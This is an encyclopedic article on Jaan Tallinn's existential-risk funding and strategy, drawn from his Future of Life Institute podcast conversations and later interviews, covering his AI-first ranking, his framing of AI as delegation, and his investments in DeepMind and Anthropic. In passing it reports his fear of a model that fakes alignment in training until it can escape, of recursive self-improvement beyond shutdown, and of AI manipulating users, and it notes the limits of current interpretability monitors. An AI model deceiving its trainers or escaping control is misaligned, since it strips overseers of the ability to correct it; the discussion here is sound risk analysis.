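# Jaan Tallinn's existential-risk strategy in his Future of Life Institute Podcast conversations

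## Tallinn's path into existential-risk funding and the two conversations

Jaan Tallinn (born 1972) is an Estonian programmer and investor who helped write the file-sharing program Kazaa and the internet-calling program Skype. Since 2009 he has given money and time to work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. He co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He also invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic, which build frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time).

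Tallinn has explained his thinking twice on FLI's podcast, in April 2021 with its host Lucas Perry and in 2023 with Nathan Labenz, who hosts the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He argues there that AI is the first risk to deal with, that a funder can steer AI companies from inside, and that the companies are in a race that has to pause. He assesses his own past strategy in passing, often while answering a question about something else, so a reader has to collect these remarks and compare them with what he said elsewhere and what happened later.

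### From Skype to Yudkowsky

Tallinn studied physics and worked as a programmer throughout university. He told Edge in 2015 that he and some classmates wrote a simple action game in 1989 and sold it to Sweden for about $5,000 in hard currency, which was a lot of money while the Soviet rouble was collapsing. They made games for a decade. Then graphics cards arrived, storytelling began to matter more than clever programming, and the group moved into internet work, where they met Niklas Zennström and Janus Friis. Together they made Kazaa, which brought them a good deal of legal trouble, and then Skype.

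Skype started in late 2002 as a scheme for sharing Wi-Fi connections. The team wanted to add existing internet-calling software to attract users, but none of the programs worked properly behind firewalls. So they wrote their own with a peer-to-peer design, which let users connect without waiting for an internet provider to set up a server. They soon dropped the Wi-Fi idea. Tallinn was one of seven people who received founding shares, and he sold his when eBay bought the company in September 2005. He stayed at Skype until 2009, when a licensing lawsuit put him and the company on opposite sides. When he returned half a year later, the company had moved on without him.

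According to Popular Science's 2018 article *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, Tallinn came across an online essay called "Staring into the Singularity" in 2007. In it, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist in California, predicted that human civilisation would end with the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people across a broad range of fields. Yudkowsky had written more than 1,000 essays and posts, many of them on a blog he shared with another writer, where they were in no useful order and had long comment threads. Tallinn wrote a program that collected the posts, sorted them by date, annotated the links and cut off each comment thread after Yudkowsky's last reply. He spent most of a year reading them, then sent Yudkowsky a cold email.

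Tallinn's accounts of when he found the essays vary a little. In April 2026 he told the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast Manifold that it was in 2008, or possibly 2007, while he had told Edge that he read them during the lawsuit. He was more precise about the meeting that followed. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, the original release of his conversation with Labenz in April 2023, he placed it "almost exactly 14 years ago", which gives the spring of 2009. The meeting took place at a Panera Bread café in Millbrae, near San Francisco, and lasted four hours.

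Tallinn went there to test the arguments. Yudkowsky's central claim was that AI will not turn out well unless people work to make it do so. Tallinn has usually explained the reasoning by comparing humans with other animals. Humans dominate the planet because of their intelligence, and gorillas live with the consequences. A machine more intelligent than its makers could put humans in the gorillas' position without malice, by being very good at bringing about something that they do not exactly want. This is why alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, is important. Recursive self-improvement, an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good put forward in 1965, struck Tallinn hardest. An AI that is good at designing AI can improve itself, the improved version can do the same job better, and after enough rounds its makers may no longer be able to turn it off.

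Tallinn looked for flaws in these arguments and found none. Yudkowsky recalled that Tallinn understood both the concepts and the details, which he said was very rare.

A programmer hunting for bugs in an argument at such a meeting can learn whether the conclusion follows from the premises, but not whether machines will become that capable, or how fast. In 2009 there was also little to observe. Looking back, Labenz called the case compelling but also highly speculative, since it came before the rise of deep learning and assumed that somebody would find a use for the world's growing compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI model). By 2018, Tallinn gave any argument he could not fault some probability rather than treating it as proven. As more people brought him plausible arguments, he grew less sure which disaster to expect, and he said he missed the days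 of one crisp idea.

### A cheque and a known name

After the meeting, Tallinn made his first contribution, a $5,000 cheque to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the nonprofit where Yudkowsky worked, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. By 2018 he had given it more than $600,000.

Tallinn thinks his reputation helped more than his donations. Many people who needed to hear Yudkowsky's arguments would not accept them from him because he had no academic standing, but they might listen to an engineer who had built Skype. Tallinn learned the arguments, put them into his own words, and presented them in talks and private meetings. He called this using his "brand" when he spoke to Labenz, and his "street credibility" when he spoke to Edge.

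He also told Edge why he chose this cause. As a consequentialist, someone who judges actions by their results, he looked for the area where one more person's effort would change the most. He thought inequality and global warming were very important, but did not think he could make a significant difference to either. Hardly anyone was working on existential risk, so he could be useful just by introducing people from different groups to one another, which he did a lot.

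Huw Price, a professor of philosophy at Cambridge, is the best evidence that Tallinn helped the cause by lending it his reputation. Tallinn says he convinced Price that the subject was important. He recalls Price saying in *The New York Times* that he had heard the arguments many times but began to take them seriously only when a man with a practical record in software did. This is only one professor, and the account is Tallinn's, but it is the effect he was hoping for. In 2012 he and Price founded CSER with Martin Rees, a well-known scientist and former Master of Trinity College who had already written a book about existential risks. Tallinn put in close to $200,000 at the start.

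Six years later CSER had about twenty researchers, who worked on climate change, nuclear war and bioweapons as well as AI. Tallinn, a co-founder of the centre, told Popular Science that the other subjects were "really just gateway drugs". His reasoning was that academics might get involved because of a threat they already accepted, and would then stay because of AI.

FLI followed in 2014, according to the London Futurists podcast. Tallinn founded it with several others, including Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who leads it. Tallinn told Labenz that Tegmark was already primed for the arguments, so he claims less credit for persuasion than he does with CSER. This makes FLI weaker evidence than CSER of the influence a famous name can have. FLI also grew on other people's money. In 2015 Elon Musk gave it $10 million, about fifty times what Tallinn had spent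 on starting CSER.

Tallinn's approach to companies began before either institute existed. At a conference he walked up to Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, a London company trying to build general AI, and in time they became friends. Tallinn believes they have known each other since about 2011. He invested in DeepMind more for a voice in the company than for a return, and eventually joined its board.

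Tallinn's investment fund joined DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1 percent of the company. He took no part in the first round, although writers often list him among the earliest investors. Tallinn has always said that his fears about AI came before the investment, and the dates support him, since he had met Yudkowsky about two years before he knew Hassabis. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, wrote instead that investing in DeepMind first ignited those fears.

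Tallinn's seat at DeepMind made the next introductions easier. According to Labenz, he had invested in nearly 180 startups by April 2023, about half a dozen of which did fundamental AI research.

### The two episodes

FLI published the first conversation, *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century*, on 21 April 2021. It runs for nearly an hour and a half, and Perry did not tie it to any event in the news. Tallinn says little about his background beyond mentioning that he has been in the "AI safety racket" for more than ten years, so the later conversation and interviews elsewhere are needed to trace his path.

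The 2021 episode covers a wide range of topics. Going by the Future of Life Institute's chapter times, Perry and Tallinn spent about fourteen minutes on the limits of human intelligence and coordination, and about as long comparing nuclear war, climate change, synthetic biology and risks that nobody has thought of yet. They spent between six and seven minutes on the adoption of AI, which Tallinn describes as a kind of delegation, ten on his AI investments and philanthropy, and just over one on regulating AI. The episode's timing matters for the discussion of his investments because five weeks later Anthropic announced its first funding round, of $124 million, which Tallinn had led.

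FLI's March 2023 open letter, which asked AI developers for a six-month pause, prompted that year's conversation. Labenz wanted to know what Tallinn and his colleagues hoped to get from it. He told listeners he would touch only briefly on Tallinn's own story and Yudkowsky's worldview, but those few minutes contain more about Tallinn's path than the whole 2021 episode. The rest concerns the state of AI at the time: what it might do to the economy, how dangerous the next round of models could be, which companies a pause would have to cover, how the race between them might go, and what a six-month pause would achieve.

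The conversation was released twice. The Cognitive Revolution published it first, on 13 April 2023, according to the directory entry Upcarta's *Pausing the AI Revolution?* (2023). FLI then released it as a special episode of its own podcast, with the same sequence of chapters but without the sponsor's message. That version came out on 6 July and lasts an hour and 41 minutes, according to the listing for Future of Life Institute's *Special* (2023). Tallinn's remarks therefore date from April, a few weeks after the pause letter, when it was too early to say much about its effects. They also predate the one-sentence public statement he signed in May 2023, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

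Tallinn co-founded FLI, the institute that runs the podcast, and Perry said so when introducing him in 2021. Labenz came from outside FLI but was a friendly questioner. He had interviewed Tallinn on stage at a conference in 2018, and in 2023 he told his audience that he hoped to show that the people asking for a pause were not "merely Luddites". FLI had written the letter they discussed, and it re-released the interview. Neither host therefore had much reason to press Tallinn on whether his strategy had worked. This doesn't make the conversations a poor guide to what he believes, and he may well have spoken more freely among friends.

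These are his only known appearances as a guest on the FLI Podcast. Gus Docker now hosts the podcast, and the latest episodes on its home page in June 2026 did not include Tallinn. He still gives long interviews elsewhere. His interview with Hsu in late April 2026, his third on Manifold, covered the pause letter, his relations with Anthropic and how his strategy had changed since 2009.

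## Why he put AI first and described it as delegation

In the 2021 Future of Life Institute episode, Perry asked Tallinn how he compared AI with synthetic biology, climate change and nuclear weapons. Tallinn ranked AI first, synthetic biology second and "unknown unknowns", the dangers nobody has thought of yet, third. He compared problems by how important they are, how tractable they are (whether more work would help) and how neglected they are. These criteria come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. He said AI came out well ahead, and then also considered urgency.

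Tallinn didn't go through the test point by point. His view on neglect is easy to infer, since neglect was his reason for choosing existential risk in the first place, but his view on tractability is harder to infer. Two years later, on The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz asked whether he saw a promising way around a central difficulty in alignment, which is that people have to judge a model's output and a capable model can exploit their blind spots. Tallinn said no, and called it an open research question. His decision to rank AI first therefore rests mostly on how likely AI is to kill everyone, and how soon.

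Tallinn ranked synthetic biology second because he considered the risk both plausible and urgent. Evolution has produced dangerous organisms without any goal of wiping out a species, but people could design a pathogen for that purpose. He had not heard a good argument that a species-ending pathogen is impossible, though he said he knew far less about biology than about computers and would defer to experts. The field was also moving quickly, in some ways faster than AI. But he thought people would have some advantage over a pathogen because it has no general intelligence and cannot plan.

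He kept third place open because AI risk and synthetic biology are both less than a century old as concepts, and the next century could well add another. Perry doubted that such a technology would be cheap and easy to make, suggesting that evolution might already have produced it if it were. Tallinn replied that evolution never produced radio or, as far as he knew, chemical explosives, because it works only in small steps. Inventions also make other inventions possible, which is why nobody could have built a quantum computer 200 years ago.

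### The argument for dealing with AI first

Tallinn starts from the claim that AI could cause extinction within the next 10 to 50 years. He calls humans "minimum viable super intelligence builders" because they are barely clever enough to build a superintelligence, and would probably have built one already if they were much cleverer. He also thinks an unaligned AI is easier to build than an aligned one, so a species that is only just clever enough will probably build the unaligned kind. He presented this to Perry as "the usual argument" and called it very plausible, but didn't defend it further.

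People who trained large models had told Tallinn that more computing power still brought better results, with no sign of diminishing returns. Diminishing returns would have reassured him, because they would have meant that the field was missing something fundamental. Without them, he thought humanity should count its remaining time in computing cycles rather than years. He expected human extinction to come through changes to the environment. A sufficiently powerful AI could re-engineer the planet, and a temperature change of 100 degrees, tiny on an astronomical scale, would kill everyone.

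He did not expect nuclear war to do the same. The bombs cannot cover enough of the Earth, and although nuclear winter is the greater danger, he thought it very plausible that between a thousand and a few million people would survive, enough to rebuild civilisation. He still called nuclear war a huge catastrophic risk, and he assumed that Estonia's capital, where he was speaking, would be high on the target lists. He made an exception for the decade up to the mid-1940s, when nobody knew whether the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The Manhattan Project's scientists calculated that it would not, and he considers their calculation the first piece of existential-risk research. He said climate change could plausibly become an existential risk, but probably not within 50 years.

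For the nuclear figure, Tallinn deferred to *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. He remembered Ord's estimate as "1% or less" but said he wasn't sure. Ord's estimate is about 1 in 1,000 over the next hundred years, the same as for climate change, so "1% or less" is correct, but 1 percent would be ten times too high. Ord's estimates for Tallinn's top three risks are higher, at about 1 in 10 for unaligned AI and about 1 in 30 each for engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made risks. This agreement is only weak support for Tallinn's ranking, because Ord's numbers are personal judgments and Tallinn had read the book.

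The ranking also depends on how much weight future people are given. Tallinn cited a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that killing everyone would be far worse than killing 99 percent of people. The extra harm goes well beyond the deaths of the last 1 percent, because extinction also prevents everyone who might have lived later. Someone who cared mainly about people alive today would have less reason to rank nuclear war so low, since a war that left a few million survivors would still kill nearly everyone.

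Tallinn's last premise is that AI is the only "meta technology" among the risks. People who get AI right can use it to deal with the others, while people who solve synthetic biology still have AI to face. The second claim is plainly true, but the first is less certain. Alignment doesn't protect against makers or users who intend harm, and a model that helps one laboratory with vaccines could help another with a pathogen. When Perry asked about AI speeding up the design of pathogens, Tallinn compared human designers with evolution and didn't discuss what AI might add.

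Another problem is that a synthetic biology disaster could come before anyone gets AI right, since by Tallinn's own account the field was already advancing. And a world that avoided the danger of advanced AI by not building it, as his later call for a pause would do for a time, would have to manage the other risks without AI's help. These objections don't overturn the ranking, which Tallinn called pragmatic, but they weaken any case for leaving the other risks until AI can solve them.

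### Handing over decisions

Tallinn has tried several ways of describing AI. One was to compare it to a rocket whose builders work on the engines without thinking much about the steering. By 2021 he preferred to describe AI as automated decision-making, which makes adopting it a kind of delegation.

In Tallinn's account, competition leads companies and armies to delegate decisions to machines for the same reason they hire staff, which is to get more done before their rivals do. Machines keep improving while human competence stays about the same, so there is always a reason to delegate more. People who take part in a company's main decisions limit the harm it does to outsiders, but under enough pressure some organisations may become fully automated. Nobody could keep up with them, just as nobody can follow automated trading now, and they might make deeply unethical decisions because machines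 do not care.

AI differs from a bad employee in this indifference. A bad employee can do a great deal of damage but still needs air, food and a mild climate. Robots need none of these, which is why people send them into space and radioactive areas. Tallinn calls AI "more alien than Alien", the film monster. A creature that evolved on a planet like Earth would probably have eyes like ours, whereas AI comes from a process with quite different constraints.

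The comparison with delegation explains the danger clearly without any talk of conscious or malicious machines. Managers have seen delegated tasks go wrong and know some ways to prevent it, and Tallinn thinks some of those methods may carry over to AI. The comparison is less helpful in explaining why people couldn't take the decisions back, as a manager can from an employee. For that, Tallinn relies on the coordination problem, in which each party does what suits it alone and all end up worse off than if they had agreed. He told Perry that people join races because others have joined them, and then can't get out.

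At the end of the episode, Tallinn suggested playing "Taboo the Word", a game in which people stop using a vague word and spell out what they mean. He suggested replacing "AI" with "automated non-human decision maker", and AI adoption with "delegation to non-human increasingly competent machines". Perry said he felt the same way about "AI alignment", and Tallinn admitted that he had no replacement for it. The exercise makes people think about who is deciding what, but the new wording isn't neutral, because "increasingly competent" is a forecast that a sceptic might reject.

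Perry asked whether describing AI as delegation assumes that AI systems are agents, which pursue goals by acting in the world. His counterexamples were an oracle that only answers questions and a set of AI services that each perform one task. Tallinn replied that making decisions is a broader idea than being an agent, since even an oracle has to decide which sources to consult and which answer to put first. He agreed that the distinction was valuable, because non-agents seem safer to delegate to as long as people can keep them from becoming agents. He also liked the idea of AI that works on chemistry or biology and has no model of people. As an example of the opposite, he cited Facebook, whose AI he said manipulates its users.

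Developers have mostly moved toward more delegation. By April 2023 hobbyists were putting GPT-4 in a loop, giving it a goal and letting it assign tasks to itself. Tallinn cited this to Labenz as an answer to people who had said AI would be safe because nobody would make it an agent with bad goals. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes a timeline of the company's own work, in which agents now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents.

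### Why speed matters more than bandwidth

Elon Musk's company Neuralink makes brain implants, partly in the hope of helping people keep up with AI. People take in information quickly through their eyes and ears but express it slowly, by speaking or typing, so a direct connection to a computer could help. Tallinn accepted that this output is very slow and could become orders of magnitude faster. But he thought a much larger obstacle would remain, because people think between a million and a billion times more slowly than an AI would. He quoted a joke by the economist Robin Hanson, who compared Musk's plan to making horses competitive with cars with stronger ropes.

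Tallinn said that to compete, people would have to upload their minds to computers and run them faster. He expected AI built from scratch to arrive first.

He did not explain where his figure came from. Comparing hardware gives a similar number, since a neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second and a computer chip goes through billions of cycles. But cycles per second don't measure speed of thought, and a language model performs an enormous number of operations to produce a single word. When Labenz suggested in 2023 that the slowness of language models was lucky, Tallinn agreed but called it "a temporary advantage". He said the human brain shows that a mind does not have to be that slow, and that language models might go on to develop another kind of AI. His argument about bandwidth would hold even if the factor were much smaller than a million, because people would still fall behind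 if they had to approve each decision.

### Handing over AI development

Labenz also asked which thresholds worried him most. Tallinn said people should perhaps keep a human in the loop in many areas, but the most obvious was AI development, which companies were already rushing to delegate. Once language models can develop AI better than any human researcher, he said, the most capable systems on the planet will appear without human help and possibly without anyone consulting a human. This is the recursive self-improvement that had struck him in Yudkowsky's arguments, described as delegation. He did not count Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method that uses AI to hold a model to written principles, as this kind of delegation. In that method, one AI constrains another but does not design its successor.

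The best outside evidence on this threshold is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI.

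METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. This counts against Tallinn's idea of measuring humanity's remaining time in computing cycles, because better methods can get more out of each cycle.

The estimate is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when it included models from other companies. Outsiders can't properly check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

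Tallinn's threshold, though, is about replacing researchers, not speeding them up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, but that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting such contributions could come soon. Anthropic's timeline likewise puts agents that build and train models themselves in the future, at "20XX?".

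Anthropic has a lower threshold of its own. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). The company's safety policy sets the threshold at twice the fastest rate of progress it sustained before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. The threshold applies whether Anthropic observes such progress or only expects it. Cotra thought the company had already crossed it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had crossed the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

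AI companies had not reached Tallinn's threshold by November 2026, but they were much closer than when he named it. The threshold may also be a late warning, because if delegation gives away control a little at a time, as he argues, a company could lose track of its research direction well before its models are better than its best researcher.

### His verdicts on the field

In 2021 Tallinn told Perry that when he started working on AI risk, the people building AI were very dismissive of the danger. Older researchers still pushed back a little, he said, but capable young ones readily agreed that there was an alignment problem. He concluded that, at least in the West, a lack of awareness that AI could be dangerous no longer seemed to be a problem. This was too optimistic. Two years later he named Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, two of the best-known researchers in the field, as dismissing the risks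 completely. His claim that the alignment community, which he helps to fund, had grown a lot in the previous five or six years was better supported.

By 2023 he also thought the alignment problem had become much clearer. Developers train a model by rewarding its behaviour because they can't see its motives. Many different motives could produce the same good behaviour, and training can't distinguish between them. In Tallinn's words, developers pick "essentially random minds" out of a class that behaves in a certain way. He is most afraid that a model could realise it is in training and act as if it had the goal its developers want until it can escape.

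Tallinn gave human evolution as a precedent. Natural selection favoured ancestors who reproduced, but it gave them habits and desires that happened to lead to children at the time, without any understanding of that goal. In the modern world, many of those desires no longer lead to children. A selection process can therefore produce motives that no longer lead to what it selected for once conditions change. The comparison doesn't show how often this will happen with AI, whose developers can at least test a model under new conditions and retrain it.

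Tallinn was disappointed by the infighting he saw during his two years on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, where people who study the harms of existing AI fought with people who think about future AI. The first group treats AI as one more technology with ethical and legal problems, such as those raised by face recognition. The second worries about systems that don't exist yet, such as AI that builds AI in ways people can't easily control. Tallinn heard the first group accuse the second of being captured by science fiction, and the second accuse the first of working on things that would soon be irrelevant.

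Tallinn thought the two camps could divide the work, with one using more empirical methods and the other more abstract ones. He belongs to the abstract camp, so this is a participant's account, but he blamed both. The division he described has since changed. In 2021, AI that helps develop AI was a subject for the abstract thinkers, but five years later METR could study it from company records.

Tallinn was most critical of how developers make AI. Programmers built the expert systems of the 1980s by interviewing specialists and writing down their rules, so anyone could see why a program reached its answer. In supervised learning, which came next, people label examples and the machine finds the pattern. Developers now train large language models to predict the next word in huge amounts of unlabelled text, without specifying what the models must learn to do so. Tallinn calls this "summon and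 tame". A company spends hundreds of millions of dollars summoning a mind it can't control, then examines it and tries to tame it. He thinks this works while the mind is weak, but may not work for much longer.

Recent work at Anthropic partly supports Tallinn. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why the company's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has moved away from its aim of understanding them completely. One reason is that capable models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who read its written reasoning may miss more.

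The same team is having more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them. Developers could eventually use such tools to learn something about a model's motives as well as its behaviour. For now, Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

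## Investing in AI companies and making grants

In the 2021 Future of Life Institute episode, Perry asked Tallinn how he could worry about AI and still invest in the companies that build it. Tallinn divides his time between investing and philanthropy. Most of his grants go to people who study how to make AI safe, which he described as doing the homework for AI developers. His investments give him access to those developers.

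### The case for investing

Tallinn has some credibility with both AI developers and safety researchers, so he thought he could connect them. Sometimes he bought a small stake in a company just to have a "ticket" to talk to people there. He joked that he invested in AI companies so that he could hang around in their kitchens and talk about the dangers of AI, which he said he had literally done. The researchers he met there were often more worried than their bosses, and in his view more reasonable. He said bringing the two groups together through these small stakes had "worked pretty well". He gave no example of a company changing a decision as a result, so his remark is better evidence that he gained access to the companies than that he influenced them.

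His larger investments had another purpose, which was to displace the worst kind of money, which he called "profit maximizing money". He said that if he didn't invest, a company would get the money from someone else, whereas people who criticise his investments assume it would go without. By investing, he could change the cap table, the list of a company's shareholders.

Venture capital firms were his main example. They raise money from pension funds, banks and endowments and invest it in startups. Their managers owe those backers a profit, and a manager who gives it up for the good of humanity risks being personally sued by them. Angel investors use their own money, so the law doesn't require them to maximise profit, though Tallinn admitted that many do. His "most humble claim" was that he could give up profits if they turned out to be a bad idea, especially if the founders felt uneasy about,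 say, a military contract.

By 2023 Tallinn's pitch to founders was that he had no boss and could do good by walking away from profits. He said on The Cognitive Revolution that founders usually responded well to it. He trusts founders more than the managers who come later, because people who join an established company to make a career tend to be those who suit its incentives. He also looked for co-investors who were as free as he was, so that friendly shareholders would own more of the company.

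The strongest version of the argument for investing is that a company like DeepMind would have found investors without Tallinn. On this view, its founders are better off with a shareholder who supports them when safety costs money than with one who opposes the spending, and he can meanwhile introduce them to safety researchers. Staying out would have spared him any complicity, but it would not have slowed anyone down.

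### Would someone else have paid?

If other investors would have supplied the same sum at the same time, Tallinn's money does not speed the company up, so any benefit has to come from what he does as an investor. If they would have hesitated or offered less, his money does speed the company up, and his influence has to do enough good to outweigh that acceleration.

Tallinn told Labenz that he had always had a dilemma about accelerating the companies and had tried to own just enough to have a voice. In 2024 he told Manifold that he was "always like a small investor". That fairly describes his 1 percent stake in DeepMind, but it fits Anthropic less well, since he led its first round. Anthropic (2021) named James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Eric Schmidt among the other investors. Tallinn's share of the $124 million may have been modest, but a lead investor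 usually negotiates the terms and gives others the confidence to join.

The named investors did not include a venture capital firm, which matches the plan Tallinn had described to Perry. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023), he got in touch as soon as he heard that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was leaving OpenAI. He thought it was great to have a company focused on safety, but he also said "this is proliferation", because one more competitor could speed up all the others. That concern is a reason for him not to invest only if Anthropic might have struggled to raise the money without him. Its founders had worked on GPT-3 and could probably have raised money elsewhere, though perhaps not as quickly.

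In 2026, Tallinn gave Manifold an example of the harm proliferation can do. Hassabis had once planned to build a comfortable lead at DeepMind, then stop and use the time to make AI safer. The plan failed once OpenAI appeared, followed by Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI came first, so Anthropic was not the main cause, but by Tallinn's own account Anthropic, whose first funding round he led, made such a lead harder to hold.

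The displacement argument also has a gap that Tallinn didn't discuss with either host. An investor who misses out on one AI company can put the money into a rival. Tallinn may therefore improve one company's list of shareholders without reducing the amount of profit-maximising money in the industry, and his own investment would add to the industry's total funding.

### From the first round to the flotation

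Friendly shareholders don't always keep their shares. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and gave heavily to causes linked to effective altruism, led Anthropic's second round in 2022, and Tallinn invested again. FTX then collapsed, and its bankruptcy estate sold a stake of roughly 8 percent in Anthropic to institutional buyers in 2024 for a reported $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Those buyers had no reason to share Bankman-Fried's intentions, whatever they were.

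Anthropic first took venture capital in its third round, when a partner at Spark Capital joined its board. Amazon and Google invested far more. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) cited estimates that Amazon owned a mid-to-high-teens percentage of Anthropic, and Anthropic had promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years.

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. It raised $107.3 billion, including a private placement, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever*. That is more than 860 times the size of the round Tallinn led. After the IPO, the venture firms Menlo and Lightspeed each held a stake worth about $25 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*.

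Friendly investors displaced others for a funding round or two. In 2021 a handful of rich people could pay for most of what Anthropic needed, but frontier models later became so expensive that no group of friendly investors could have kept other investors out.

Early investors might still matter if they help founders write rules that bind later investors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a public purpose against profit. Augment describes a trust of five people with no financial interest in the company, who gain the right over time to elect a majority of its board. These arrangements do what Tallinn wanted friendly shareholders to do, without depending on anyone keeping their shares. He did not claim credit for them in either podcast conversation.

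### How much influence he kept

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Nine years later Tallinn was still friends with Hassabis and saw him on about every second trip to London, but the friendship gave him no vote in the company's decisions. He told Labenz that he didn't have much visibility into DeepMind. He had heard that it was being more careful about what it published, but he hadn't checked. He was sympathetic to its leaders, who had to work within the constraints of a Google subsidiary.

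Tallinn turned down a seat on Anthropic's board because he thought it would be a conflict of interest and would interfere with his work at FLI. He wanted someone he trusted in the seat, and argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who had moved to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Tallinn became a non-voting board observer.

Tallinn's ties to Anthropic also limited what he could say in public. When Labenz asked him about a leaked Anthropic fundraising document, Tallinn said he couldn't comment because he was an investor and board observer. He said only that the document, if accurate, was strong evidence of a race that was going to get people killed.

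By April 2026, Tallinn had less influence over Anthropic. He told Hsu that the company's board had grown and that each stakeholder had less and less say. He also said that events moved so fast that they were hard to follow for anyone living out of town, as he did. When Hsu asked whether he had played a part in the company's decision to hold back its Mythos model that spring, he answered "not directly". He said he doesn't think he can make a company do something it doesn't want to do.

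Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also invested in Anthropic's first round and became a board observer, he says "to promote safety". *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* article from the day the company went public, which reported his worry that Anthropic, and AI in general, was advancing too quickly for society to control. Both men had the motives that Tallinn's argument requires of a shareholder, but neither could set the company's pace.

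When Tallinn spoke to Labenz, his latest investment in fundamental AI research was Conjecture, a London company. It trained language models, though not the most advanced ones, and tried to combine weaker models into systems whose behaviour is easier to predict. Tallinn was "much more positive" about this trade-off between safety and capability, and liked that the company concentrated on the danger of AI rather than on exciting commercial contracts. If his money sped up Conjecture, the harm would probably be small, so he hardly needs the displacement argument to defend the investment. But a stake in Conjecture gives him no influence over the companies that build the most advanced models.

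### His verdicts after 2021

Tallinn told Labenz in April 2023 that spending time at Anthropic felt materially different from spending time at DeepMind, and that Anthropic had much more of a safety culture. He didn't think this justified "risking everything". He said a group's safety-consciousness is a second-order effect compared with the massive risk it takes with everyone's lives. That view is a bigger problem for his investment strategy than he acknowledged, because safety culture is one of the few things a friendly shareholder with access to the company can hope to improve.

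Two weeks later Semafor published its interview with him, under a headline that ended "but he thinks he failed". The reporter wrote that Tallinn now believed his strategy was "doomed", while Tallinn himself is quoted as saying "Plan A failed". He described a dissonance between being concerned in private and publicly avoiding any steps that would address the problem. He was disappointed that Anthropic and other companies he had funded had not signed the pause letter. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company has a policy of not signing petitions.

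Tallinn conceded that private concern had not led to public action. He did not say that investing had made things worse. He still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious lab he had seen, and said it could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but had waited to deal with safety concerns. But he wasn't sure that Anthropic, or anyone, should be building such models.

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Tallinn told Semafor that the crisis showed the fragility of voluntary governance schemes motivated by effective altruism, and that "the world should not rely on such governance working as intended". Semafor presented him as questioning the merits of running companies on that philosophy. One reader objected that he had said nothing against effective altruism, only that these governance mechanisms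 weren't enough. Tallinn's quoted words support the reader's interpretation. They also apply to Anthropic's trust, which the company also adopted voluntarily.

When Hsu asked Tallinn in 2024 whether he visited Anthropic and yelled at Amodei to stop, he said he didn't try, because it wouldn't work. As before, he said he invested to have a voice and to displace investors who don't care. He was still investing, through a full-time team, whenever he saw a chance to make a group safer. But he was changing his broader strategy. After more than a decade of mainly supporting safety research, he wanted more direct action, such as backing competent groups to develop new technical approaches or promote legislation.

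One reason to doubt the research was that developers could use it too. Tallinn told Hsu that advances in safety went almost immediately into making models more capable, because someone who understands a model better can also improve it. In 2026 he said more generally that "sign uncertainties are everywhere". A funder can be fairly confident of having an effect but much less confident that the effect is good. His grants therefore face a version of the objection that people usually make to his investments.

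### How the S-process divides up money

Tallinn thinks donors can make better decisions with better software. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a method called the S-process, which he compared to a three-layer neural network, with applicants at the bottom, recommenders in the middle and funders at the top.

Each recommender first investigates the applicants and rates them independently, giving each one three numbers that describe a marginal value function, a curve showing the value of the next dollar at each level of funding. The curve normally falls, because an organisation spends its first dollars on what it needs most. The recommenders then debate one another's ratings in recorded discussions. They can change their minds, but they don't have to agree. The funders review these discussions and rate the recommenders.

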